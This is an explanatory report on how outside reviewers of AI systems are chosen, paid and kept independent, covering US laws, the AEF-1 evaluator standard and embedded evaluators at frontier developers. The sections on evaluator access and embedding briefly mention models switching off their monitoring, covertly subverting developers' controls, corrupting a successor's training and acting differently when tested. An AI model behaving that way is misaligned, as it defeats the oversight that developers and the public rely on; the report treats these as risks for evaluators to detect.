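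Applicants have to propose much of the content themselves. They must describe the harms they want to prevent, define an acceptable level of risk for each, choose metrics and targets, and explain how they will check that AI models continue to meet those targets. For example, an applicant that wanted to verify hiring software could propose an impact ratio of at least 0.80 for every age group and name the data it would use, while another could propose 0.60. Comparing such proposals is a sensible use of a pilot, but a buyer will need to know which target a product met.

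New York State's RAISE Act, which covers frontier developers, does not require an outside audit. A December 2025 account on Mondaq listed a yearly independent audit among the Act's requirements. Legislators then amended the Act, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) confirms that the final version omits the audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

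Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that a large developer releasing a frontier model must still disclose a summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing the model's catastrophic risks. A developer could comply by stating that no outsider was involved. California's 2025 frontier law has the same disclosure rule. An early version also required a yearly audit, but legislators removed it.

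### How the enacted laws compare

| Law | Is outside review mandatory? | Who qualifies reviewers? | How does it define independence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, for employers that use covered hiring tools | Nobody in advance | Impartial judgement; no past or present role in the tool; no job or significant financial interest during the audit |
| California SB 813 | No | Government Operations Agency, by designation | Free from the reviewed company's control; managed conflicts; no pay that depends on results |
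| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | Government Operations Agency keeps the register without having to test competence | No ties likely to impair independence; no review of one's own work; limits on employment |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly for large frontier developers | The developer chooses an auditor that meets the statutory requirements | No financial interest in either direction; no pay that depends on results |
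| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | Department of Consumer Protection, for the pilot | An independent third party that the department approves |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Not applicable | Not applicable; developers disclose evaluators' involvement |

Under all of these laws that deal with outside reviewers, the reviewed company or its customer can still choose and pay the reviewer. The laws of 2026 also leave a large gap between frontier models and ordinary products. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues note this gap in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) and argue that lawmakers have concentrated on catastrophic risk at the expense of more common harms. They point out that one model may both draft emails and screen job applicants, and that perhaps only the screening needs outside review. An employer would learn almost nothing from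 an Illinois audit of the model's developer about how the model ranks older applicants.

### Proposals in Congress

Two federal proposals would go further than the Illinois law. One is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year, and would override some state AI laws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs and set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest. Kalkar and colleagues note that the draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which would remove one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

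The same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. It would also override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about frontier risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, according to MLex (2026). The Illinois audit requirement seems clearly covered. California's register might partly remain in force, because it mainly regulates auditors and covers far more than frontier models.

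The bill had not advanced by 10 September 2026, and both texts were still proposals in October. Illinois can let developers comply with federal audit and reporting rules instead of its own if the federal government adopts rules that are at least as strict.

### Does a register lend credit to poor audits?

At a hearing in July 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature. It argued that a register without clear standards would encourage audits of uneven quality and create distrust, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, complained that AI auditing lacked standards, rules of professional conduct and sufficient resources.

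Supporters replied that the bill did not order any audits and would make auditors accountable for the audits they performed. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it would set minimum standards for transparency, competence and ethics. This fairly answers the complaint about professional conduct. Industry groups had themselves asked for a framework that would keep auditors independent, punish misconduct and protect confidential information. The final law provides the first two, but legislators dropped the confidentiality rule.

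AB 1405 is weaker on technical standards. Auditors must follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and SB 813 no longer includes the commission that would have written new ones. Suppose two registered firms audit the hiring software's controls against age discrimination. One accepts a written policy, while the other asks for tests that change applicants' graduation years. Both audits could satisfy AB 1405.

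The registration number could also mislead buyers. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but auditors must display the number clearly in every advertisement. Most buyers will see the advertisement and never visit the website, so they could easily take an official number as a sign of quality, as the Chamber feared.

Removing bad auditors would help, but the agency's investigations begin when someone reports misconduct. The reviewed company receives the audit report and has little reason to complain if it is too lenient. Rejected applicants may never see it. The auditor's own employees are therefore the most likely to complain, so the whistleblower rules matter more than they first appear to. New York City received only two complaints, which suggests that relying on the public to report violations is risky.

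Fees could also affect who registers. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the register. If fees had to cover $5 million and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small testing laboratory might leave the market. The agency may charge less than its costs if the legislature makes up the difference.

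Companies already sell AI audits, and if California waited for complete standards before opening a register, it would have no specific way to remove bad auditors. A register is worth having for that reason, but auditors should not advertise their registration number without the disclaimer beside it. The agency can adopt further professional standards and regulations before the register opens in 2029. It could require the disclaimer and restore the ban on auditors joining a company within 12 months of auditing it.

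## On what terms do outside evaluators test frontier models?

Neither European nor American law yet requires a developer to let outsiders test a frontier model before release. The Illinois audits start in 2028, and the European code of practice is voluntary. An evaluator therefore gets access only if the developer agrees, and the contract between them determines what the evaluator may see and publish.

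According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers control the terms of an outside evaluation whether they commission and pay for it or only allow it. In its safety framework, for example, OpenAI promised to work with outside evaluators only if it thought a release needed deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the framework 25 per cent on its commitment to have third parties replicate its evaluations.

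Anyone can test a released model as an ordinary customer, without a contract. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers who do this risk losing access or facing legal threats. Their findings also come too late to affect the decision to release the model.

### What AEF-1 requires

Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI, published a standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a nonprofit research organisation, founded and chairs the Forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND and SecureBio among the other founding members and reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

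AEF-1, a standard by Stosz, Elmgren, Foster and colleagues, applies to individual evaluations, so an organisation could meet it in one project but not the next. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help people make biological weapons, co-developed the standard and has published an account of how it applies each part.

**Access.** The evaluator needs at least open-ended query access, so it can send the model any prompt, and ideally access to the model's internals. SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the one customers will get, and another without safety filters or safety training. If its access was inadequate, SecureBio says so in its public report.

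**Time and resources.** The evaluator needs enough time for a thorough assessment and enough computing power to explore and repeat tests.

**Freedom of method and interpretation.** The evaluator decides what to test, how to test it and how to present the results. SecureBio controls the analysis and writes its own public reports.

**Payment.** SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on its results. It asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others, and it discloses which in each public report. No developer may have financial or organisational control over its research.

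SecureBio discloses potential conflicts of interest relevant to an assessment. AEF-1 includes a check on evaluators' employment and requires disclosure if a competitor of the developer owns the evaluator.

**Publication.** The evaluator describes its methods and results in enough detail for readers to interpret them. SecureBio shows the developer its report before publication so that the developer can point out confidential business information, but developers may not remove findings for being unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds details that could help someone cause harm. Whenever it removes something, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

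The rules on conflicts of interest have drawn the sharpest criticism. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard is too lenient about family and friends. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves, and sets up an organisation that evaluates the company. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at the company for four times his salary.

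The point about job offers is fair, and the problem would be easy to fix. California's new law already forbids individual auditors to seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. Bak-Coleman's complaint that AEF-1 cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing current evaluations is harder to answer, because a developer doesn't have to invite evaluators back even if they follow the standard perfectly.

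### Types of model access

Developers and evaluators both speak of "access", but the word covers very different arrangements.

| Type of access | What the evaluator can do | What this helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | Send prompts and read answers, as a customer would | How the product behaves, but only after release |
| Early version | Test the model while the developer is still working on it | Problems that the developer can fix before release |
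| Version without safeguards | Ask for harmful help that the finished product should refuse | What the model could do if someone got around the safeguards |
| Reasoning traces | Read the text a model produces while working towards an answer | Whether the model is hiding an ability or trying to deceive |
| Model internals | Inspect the model's workings or train it further | Abilities that prompts alone fail to bring out |
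| Employee-like access | Examine training, internal use and the company's own controls | Risks that arise before release or outside the model itself |

A deeper type of access does not always replace a shallower one. An evaluator who has only a version of the model without safeguards can measure the model's knowledge of virology but needs the finished product to test how well the safeguards work, so SecureBio requests both.

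For GPT-5, OpenAI gave evaluators early versions and the results of some of its own tests. Evaluators working on cybersecurity and biology could test the model with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read its reasoning traces, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). By default, OpenAI provides only models intended for release, and it decides when an evaluation needs more access.

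### What developers offer

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body with a name similar to that of the evaluators' group, describes the developers' side. Its report lists three purposes for outside assessments: confirming a developer's safety claims, making its methods more robust, and supplementing its expertise. For example, an outside team might check a developer's claim that its model can't plan a cyberattack, or supply virologists the developer doesn't employ.

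The report says all of this can happen "where appropriate". It describes what member companies do and gives evaluators no rights. The purposes also start from the developer's own risk assessment, whereas AEF-1 starts from what evaluators need to reach their own conclusions. The same project could satisfy both, but the difference matters when an evaluator wants to investigate a risk that the developer hasn't asked about.

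Outsiders can learn more from contracts than from statements of purpose, but developers seldom publish their contracts. OpenAI has published what it calls illustrative excerpts from its agreements. These let evaluators use their work for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial, it reveals no confidential information without permission, and OpenAI gives its "review and approval in writing" before publication.

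The definition of confidential information covers unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. Suppose an evaluator tests an early version in May and finds that it switches off its monitoring in 8 of 200 tasks. OpenAI trains the model further and releases a better-behaved version in June. One excerpt exempts non-commercial research papers about the publicly available version from the duty of secrecy. But the May version was never released to the public, so the evaluator would still need OpenAI's approval to publish the 8 cases. The same excerpt ends the duty after two years, except for trade secrets, but few people may care about the model by then.

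OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such a review. These reports show that evaluators can get approval, but not how many findings they left out because they expected OpenAI to object. SecureBio's practice is better for readers, since the developer can ask it to remove specific secrets but has no say over the rest.

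These excerpts also make the contract's terms confidential, so a reader who wants to know whether the developer could have blocked a report may have to rely on what the developer chooses to disclose. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an outside assessment should disclose, including the system tested, the tools available to it, the methods used to elicit its abilities, and the checks on the results, but the list omits payment and the developer's right to review the report.

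OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in money, free use of its models (API credits) or both, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results, which removes the most direct conflict of interest, but assessors still have an interest in being hired again. Free credits can also make an evaluator dependent on a developer, even though they can't be spent on anything else. If an evaluator needs $200,000 worth of model use a year and a developer provides it free, the evaluator would have to raise that sum elsewhere if a dispute ended the arrangement.

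The published excerpts don't cover timing, so they wouldn't prevent a deadline of less than a week, like the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The commitments of September 2026

In September 2026, under growing public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" outside evaluators. Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

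The evaluators' response came on 18 September in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it at first. The letter's conditions include these:

- Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest.
- Frontier developers should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, have other significant commercial business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
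- Each developer should embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree, with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, their findings, their access and the wider terms of the work.

A contract that keeps its own terms secret would not meet the last condition.

By 15 October, METR staff had begun to receive access close to that of Anthropic's employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators and was in early talks with several others, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

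Unlike METR and SecureBio, Accenture is a large consultancy. Kalkar and colleagues describe the arrangement as a partnership to create a full-service evaluation practice. Accenture can supply many staff quickly and has experience working inside other companies. But if it also earned significant income from selling other services to Anthropic, or jointly with it, it would fail the Forum's condition on commercial business, even if its evaluation team held no shares and wrote an honest report.

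OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

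Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to work within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They will examine whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

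OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is an important improvement on the terms in the earlier contract excerpts. If OpenAI refused to show Apollo the records of one training run, Apollo could presumably tell readers that its conclusions don't cover that run.

Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings soon threatened the independence of the embedded evaluations, and that limits on information and time raised doubts about the quality of their methods. Disputes over publication are hard to avoid where a developer has a legitimate reason to withhold some facts and a commercial reason to withhold others. The same paragraph may both reveal a security weakness and embarrass the company. Unless the contract names someone else to decide, the developer can usually block publication by refusing approval.

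### Does embedding help or harm independence?

The case for embedding evaluators is based on what outsiders can't see. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this isn't enough.

Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before customers get it. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt the training of its successor. Other risks depend as much on the company as on the model, including the risk that its monitoring misses some of the places where the model runs. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. An evaluator who can examine training and internal use is more likely to notice these problems.

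Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine that material and give the public their reasoned conclusions. This is the usual argument for auditing, and a good one.

Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding makes it normal for evaluators to work on the developer's terms, and that evaluations will come to serve developers more than the public. Independent evaluation already depends on the goodwill of a few companies. In the trade press, Abdullahi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's arrangement with Anthropic raised questions about independent oversight. Evaluators who spend months beside a company's engineers may also come to accept the engineers' assumptions, which accountants call a familiarity threat.

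Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, observes that the idea of embedding evaluators is borrowed from the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a public body, so a plant's owner can't replace them with friendlier ones. An AI developer, however, can decline to renew an evaluator's contract.

Bak-Coleman also questions how independent the evaluators were to begin with. Many of the Forum's twelve members grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made AI risk one of its priorities, and people move between these groups and AI companies. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such ties make evaluators more likely to share blind spots, such as concentrating on catastrophic risks and neglecting everyday harms. But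 they don't show that any finding is wrong, and a field this small would struggle to find experts without them. The Forum calls for several evaluators with differing viewpoints, but adding evaluators doesn't help if they all share the same views.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. An evaluator can work in the developer's office and remain independent if it may publish without approval and can't be removed over an unwelcome finding. Without those protections, working from its own office makes it no safer from pressure. Embedded evaluators do have more at stake, because they have more access to lose.

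Access also does not guarantee useful results, which is the concern behind Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Apollo Research, itself an embedded evaluator, concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. Six people could finish testing a claim such as "our monitoring covers all internal use" in four months, and readers could hold the company to it.

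### Designing a test and controlling what it runs on

AEF-1 assumes that an evaluator has some access to assess. In their PAAI framework (Power, Access, Adequacy and Independence), Adan and colleagues ask the prior question of who controls the resources that make an evaluation possible.

Power over a test is divided into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what the test measures and how, including its tasks, scoring and definition of harm. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access the test needs. Suppose an evaluator tests software that ranks job applicants by writing 5,000 pairs of applications, with the two in each pair identical except for graduation year. The evaluator has design authority, but if it can run the test only through an account that the vendor can close at any time, the vendor has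 infrastructure authority.

The other three parts of the framework follow from this. Access concerns the terms on which evaluators get resources, such as how long access lasts and whether it can be renewed. Adequacy means that a test is rigorous enough and suits the setting where people will use the system. Independence means that evaluators can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue their work without anyone else's approval.

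Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, and to the roles of ten institutes in three tests run jointly by an international network of government AI safety institutes. Three researchers coded each African project separately from public documents and then settled their disagreements. They found four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who designs the test? | Who controls the resources? | Example |
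|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mainly others | Others | Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study led from Spain |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody | AfroBench tested models in 64 African languages on temporary credits from two providers |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition on computers paid for by a grant |
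| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office ran tests in the 2025 joint exercise on AI agents |

Four of the African projects were extractive, five were dependent and three had constrained independence. Only two, Sunbird and a South African project on text sentiment analysis, reached a high level of independence, and both controlled their design and resources. No project that controlled only its design got beyond partial independence.

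Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this finding is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for statistics. The individual cases are more informative. The ultrasound study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so a shortage of expensive hardware can't explain why the African hospitals only supplied data. They lacked the expertise, the institutional capacity and the authority to do more.

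The joint tests suggest that the problem isn't only poverty. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from annotating answers in Kiswahili to designing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the published records don't show it running a model itself. Nor do they show Canada, a rich country, running one. Either country may have chosen its role, and official reports may leave out some of what participants did.

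Kenya's case also shows why control of scoring matters. The lead institutes' tools scored Kenya's tasks, and automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan researchers were well placed to spot scoring mistakes in Kiswahili but had little control over the tools.

Adan and colleagues plan to extend the framework to evaluators in rich countries, but it already fits much of the work on frontier models. OpenAI, for example, ran its own experiments to find out how dangerous its downloadable gpt-oss models could become if a malicious user trained them further, and asked outsiders to review its methods and results. It explained that few organisations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure and expertise to run such experiments. OpenAI adopted some of the reviewers' recommendations and published which ones, along with its reasons for rejecting others.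 But the reviewers could not independently repeat the most important experiments.

Embedded evaluators may similarly see far more than before, but only through systems the developer controls. Adan and colleagues recommend renewable, multi-year access, including access to model internals when an evaluation requires it. A contract that guaranteed access to a developer's next three models, whatever the evaluator found in the first, would weaken the threat of exclusion that AEF-1 can't remove. A developer that didn't plan to exclude evaluators over their findings would give up little by signing it.

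## Would one reviewer count as independent under every set of rules?

The same firm can count as independent under one set of rules and not under another. Suppose a company asks a firm to review its AI system in December 2026. The firm advised the company on AI risk until October 2025, 14 months earlier. The company supplies 18 per cent of the firm's fees, and one member of the review team owns shares in the company. The company will pay a fixed fee for the review, and the firm hopes to sell it help fixing any problems the review finds.

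The firm could do the review as an ISO/IEC 42006 certification body, an assurance practitioner, a notified body, a Digital Services Act auditor, a New York City bias auditor, a registered California auditor or an evaluator following AEF-1. These seven sets of rules cover different subjects, from management systems to hiring tools and frontier models, and hardly any company would need reviews under all of them. The comparison here covers only their independence rules and treats California's as already in force, although the state's register opens in 2029.

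In six of the seven roles, the firm would have to change its team or its plans before it could do the work. In California, it would have to argue that its ties to the company don't impair its judgement.

### Advice that ended 14 months ago

The Digital Services Act bars auditors that provided related services in the 12 months before the audit, so the firm passes by two months. As a certifier, it fails the standard's two-year gap for related consultancies and individual advisers, which NABCB's checklist reproduces. The people who gave the advice could not take part until October 2027. The standard has no waiting period for advice from the certifier itself, because a certifier may not offer management system consultancy to anyone.

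An assurance practitioner's independence depends partly on the period its opinion covers. An opinion on the company's 2025 figures would include months when the firm was still advising the company. An opinion on 2026 alone would avoid that overlap, but the firm would still have to consider whether it was judging controls it had helped design. The AI Act bans notified bodies from consultancy that conflicts with their independence, but it doesn't specify how far back to look.

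In New York City and California, the firm's independence depends on what work it did, no matter how long ago. A bias auditor must never have been involved in developing the tool. Telling a hiring-software company to remove graduation years from its data might well count as development, but drafting a policy for the company's staff probably would not.

California's ban on auditing one's own work covers more kinds of work, including processes, controls and assessments, according to the enacted text published by CalMatters. If the firm wrote the company's procedure for assessing AI risks, it could not audit that procedure even in 2035. If it only commented on the company's draft, it could argue that its contribution wasn't material. California's 12-month bar applies to the company's former employees, so it doesn't affect a firm that advised from outside.

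A licensed accounting firm in California may follow its own professional rules instead, so if two firms gave the company the same advice, one could count as independent while the other does not.

Under AEF-1, the firm would disclose its earlier advice and could carry on, which is the leniency towards past consulting that Bak-Coleman criticised.

### 18 per cent of the firm's fees

None of the seven regimes limits the percentage of a reviewer's fees that can come from one client, and the accountants' 15 per cent threshold for audits of listed companies doesn't apply to any of these reviews. Certifiers and practitioners must judge whether their dependence on a client's fees is acceptable. The two European laws and New York City's rules only require independence or impartiality in general terms.

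California gives slightly more guidance. Reasonable pay for the audit is not, by itself, a prohibited interest, but this exemption doesn't cover payment for other work. If the audit accounted for 6 of the 18 percentage points and software testing for the other 12, the firm would still have to consider whether the testing contract was likely to impair its independence.

AEF-1 requires disclosure of financial dependence, according to Brundage and colleagues. They note that other fields typically consider a client too important once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees, but suspect that frontier AI may need a higher limit because it has so few companies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small and therefore vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they evaluate.

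Suppose the firm earns $5 million a year, including $900,000 from this company. To bring the company's share down to 15 per cent while keeping it as a client, the firm needs total fees of 900,000 / 0.15 = $6 million, or $1 million more from other clients. To reach 10 per cent, it needs total fees of $9 million, or $4 million more than it earns now. Brundage and colleagues suggest that work outside auditing, or for companies that don't develop frontier AI, could make such a limit easier to meet. But if the firm earns the extra fees by advising other AI developers, it may disqualify itself from reviewing them later.

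### A team member's shares

Share ownership is the easiest of the five facts to deal with, because the firm can replace the person who owns the shares. The accountants' code and New York City's rules both exclude a shareholder outright. According to Kalkar and colleagues, AEF-1 requires people to stand aside if they or an immediate family member holds direct equity in the company.

A certifier may not use someone with a possible conflict unless it can show that there is none, which would be difficult for a shareholder. The AI Act, the Digital Services Act and California's law do not specifically ban owning shares. California's test is whether the interest would reasonably be expected to impair independence, so the firm might defend a $200 holding but could hardly defend one worth $2 million.

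Brundage and colleagues propose a more lenient rule than AEF-1. The lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the company, but other people on the audit could if they disclose it. Many experts in frontier AI own such shares, and excluding all of them might leave too few qualified auditors. Former employees of private companies may also be unable to sell their shares at short notice. The exception is reasonable for a specialist who answers one narrow technical question, but less so for someone who helps decide the report's conclusions.

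### A fixed fee

The firm passes this test under all seven sets of rules. The accountants' code, the Digital Services Act and AEF-1 expressly forbid payment that depends on the result, while the other four rely mainly on general duties of impartiality.

A fixed fee can still influence a review. If a firm charges $100,000 and plans 50 days of work, each day brings in $2,000. Investigating an odd result for ten more days would reduce that to about $1,670, so the firm has a reason to accept an easy explanation. Binding rules on audit time limit this temptation for certifiers.

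### The hope of selling repairs

If the firm were a certifier, it would have to give up this plan, because certifiers may not even offer such services. The AI Act's ban on conflicting consultancy has much the same effect for a notified body. A Digital Services Act auditor would have to wait 12 months after the audit before selling related repairs.

An assurance practitioner may be able to sell repairs to a system it reviews if safeguards reduce the threat to its independence enough. New York City has no rule that specifically forbids an auditor from selling repairs. But repairing a tool would probably count as developing it, so the firm could never audit that tool again. Employers need a new audit every year, so the firm would lose that future work by taking the repair contract.

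Under California's law, no specific rule stops an auditor from selling the remedies that its report must describe, so the auditor has an incentive to use the report to promote its own services. If the company bought those remedies, however, the auditor could not audit them the following year.

Kalkar and colleagues think independent verification organisations should not sell repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate. They take their rule on shares from AEF-1, but they base this one on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American law that bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. Under AEF-1, the firm would at least have to disclose its plan if it posed a potential conflict of interest.

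A reviewer that hopes to be hired to fix the problems it finds may be too harsh about some and too lenient about others. A firm that sells bias testing, for example, might exaggerate problems with bias and pay less attention to security faults it can't fix. Its dependence on the company's fees gives it a reason to be lenient, but the two pressures won't cancel out, because they may affect different findings.

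### The results side by side

In the table, "J" marks a cell where the text leaves the answer to judgement.

| Reviewer and main source of the rules | Advice ended 14 months ago | 18% of fees | Team member's shares | Fixed fee | Selling repairs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 certifier (clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1 unless stated) | Fails: two-year gap (5.2.7, 5.2.10) | J: no compromising financial pressure (5.3.2) | J: replace the member unless the firm can show no conflict (5.2.13) | Passes: general duty of impartiality (5.2.1) | Fails: no consultancy (5.2.5; ISO/IEC 42006, 5.2.2.1) |
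| Assurance practitioner (IESBA code, Part 4B) | J: self-review threat (section 950) | J: size of fees (section 905) | Fails until the member sells or leaves (section 910) | Passes: only contingent fees banned (section 905) | J: threats from other services (section 950) |
| Notified body (AI Act, Article 31) | J: consultancy ban without a look-back period (31(5)) | J: independence from the provider (31(4)) | J: independence and impartiality (31(4), 31(6)) | Passes: general duty of impartiality (31(6)) | Fails: no conflicting consultancy (31(5)) |
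| Digital Services Act auditor (Article 37(3)(a)) | Passes: 12-month bar (point (i)) | J: no conflicts of interest (opening words) | J: no conflicts of interest (opening words) | Passes: only contingent fees banned (point (iii)) | Fails for 12 months if related to the audit (point (i)) |
| New York City bias auditor (definition of independent auditor) | J: no involvement in developing the tool | J: impartial judgement | Fails until the member sells or leaves: no direct financial interest | Passes: impartial judgement, with no ban on fees | J: impartial judgement |
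| Registered California auditor (section 11549.83(f)(1)) | J: no review of own material work (B) | J: no impairing interest (A) | J: no impairing interest (A) | Passes: reasonable compensation allowed (A) | J: no impairing relationship (A) |
| AEF-1 evaluator | Disclose: potential conflict | Disclose: financial dependence | Member stands aside: direct equity | Passes: pay must not depend on results | Disclose: potential conflict |

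Seventeen of the 35 cells depend on judgement. To improve its chances, the firm could replace the shareholder immediately and abandon its plan to sell repairs. It would then have to wait ten months to meet the certifiers' two-year gap. Even that might not be enough in New York City or California if its advice had shaped the thing under review, and it would still have to justify the 18 per cent.

### Prohibition, weighing and disclosure

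The rules mostly prohibit things that are easy to establish and that a reviewer can give up. Anyone can check whether a person owns shares or whether a contract includes a bonus for a favourable result. Fees are a matter of degree, so six of the regimes leave them to judgement and AEF-1 calls for disclosure. The date when past advice ended is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of influence. A reviewer who gave three days of advice that ended 11 months ago would fail the 12-month test, while one who gave three years of advice that ended 14 months ago would pass.

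Certification has the broadest bans on advice, probably because ISO and IEC wrote its general rules for established trades in which a client can usually find another certifier. The AI Evaluator Forum wrote AEF-1 for a field with far fewer qualified people. AEF-1 prohibits payment tied to results and excludes shareholders from the work, but otherwise relies heavily on disclosure.

Accountants' rules rely most on weighing threats, which lets a reviewer consider facts together. Fees of 18 per cent or advice that ended 14 months ago might each be acceptable alone, but together, and with the hope of a repair contract, they look much worse. A list of separate bans can miss that combination unless it also includes a general duty of independence, as the Digital Services Act does.

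### What each approach costs when reviewers are few

Kalkar and colleagues say that there are few qualified evaluators and that many of them work for frontier developers, either on staff or as hired evaluators. Suppose only eight firms can test a certain type of model. Two have advised its developer in the past 12 months, and three others did so in the year before that. A 12-month ban leaves six firms, but a two-year ban leaves three. A developer could also exploit the longer ban by hiring its strictest potential reviewers for small advisory jobs, which would disqualify them for two years.

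Brundage and colleagues suggest softening a long cooling-off period by letting people who have recently left a developer work as subcontractors on a specific technical question while someone else leads the audit. The risk is that the lead auditor becomes a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. Brundage and colleagues reply that this could happen under any conflict-of-interest rules, and that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has improved results in financial auditing.

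Rules that weigh threats to independence leave more firms eligible, but the usual safeguards require spare staff for a fresh team and an uninvolved reviewer. If four of a laboratory's six testers gave the advice, only two remain to do the review and check it. A small laboratory may have to decline work that a large firm could accept in the same circumstances. A reviewer may also be more willing to call a threat acceptable when the client has no other reviewer available.

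Disclosure excludes the fewest reviewers and puts little burden on them, but it leaves readers with the hardest task, judging how much a reviewer's ties have affected the findings. An employer who learns that a company supplies 18 per cent of its reviewer's fees can't calculate how much to discount a favourable finding. If every qualified reviewer has similar ties, the employer can't look for a report from a more independent one either. Disclosure may still affect how reviewers behave, since Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that publishing the terms of an audit may improve its quality.

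A shortage of reviewers excuses some conflicts more than others. Rules can ban contingent fees and the sale of repairs without excluding any reviewer willing to give them up. Long waiting periods and low fee limits could exclude much of the field, so those rules may need exceptions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to justify any departure from the usual safeguards and disclose it prominently. In this case, the firm would have to publish what it advised on, the 18 per cent figure, and its reasons for thinking neither would affect its findings.

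## Does it matter who chooses and pays the reviewer?

All seven sets of rules accept a fixed fee, because the reviewer earns the same whatever the result. But the company also decides whether to hire the reviewer again. Suppose a firm earns $50,000 a year in profit from reviewing the hiring-software company, and a critical report would lower its chance of keeping the work from 90 to 60 per cent. The report would cost the firm 0.3 × $50,000 = $15,000 in expected profit the next year, even though this year's fee is fixed.

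Evaluators of frontier models can also lose access to the next model, so even an evaluator that takes no money faces this pressure. Brundage and colleagues therefore consider it necessary, but not sufficient, to ban pay that depends on results.

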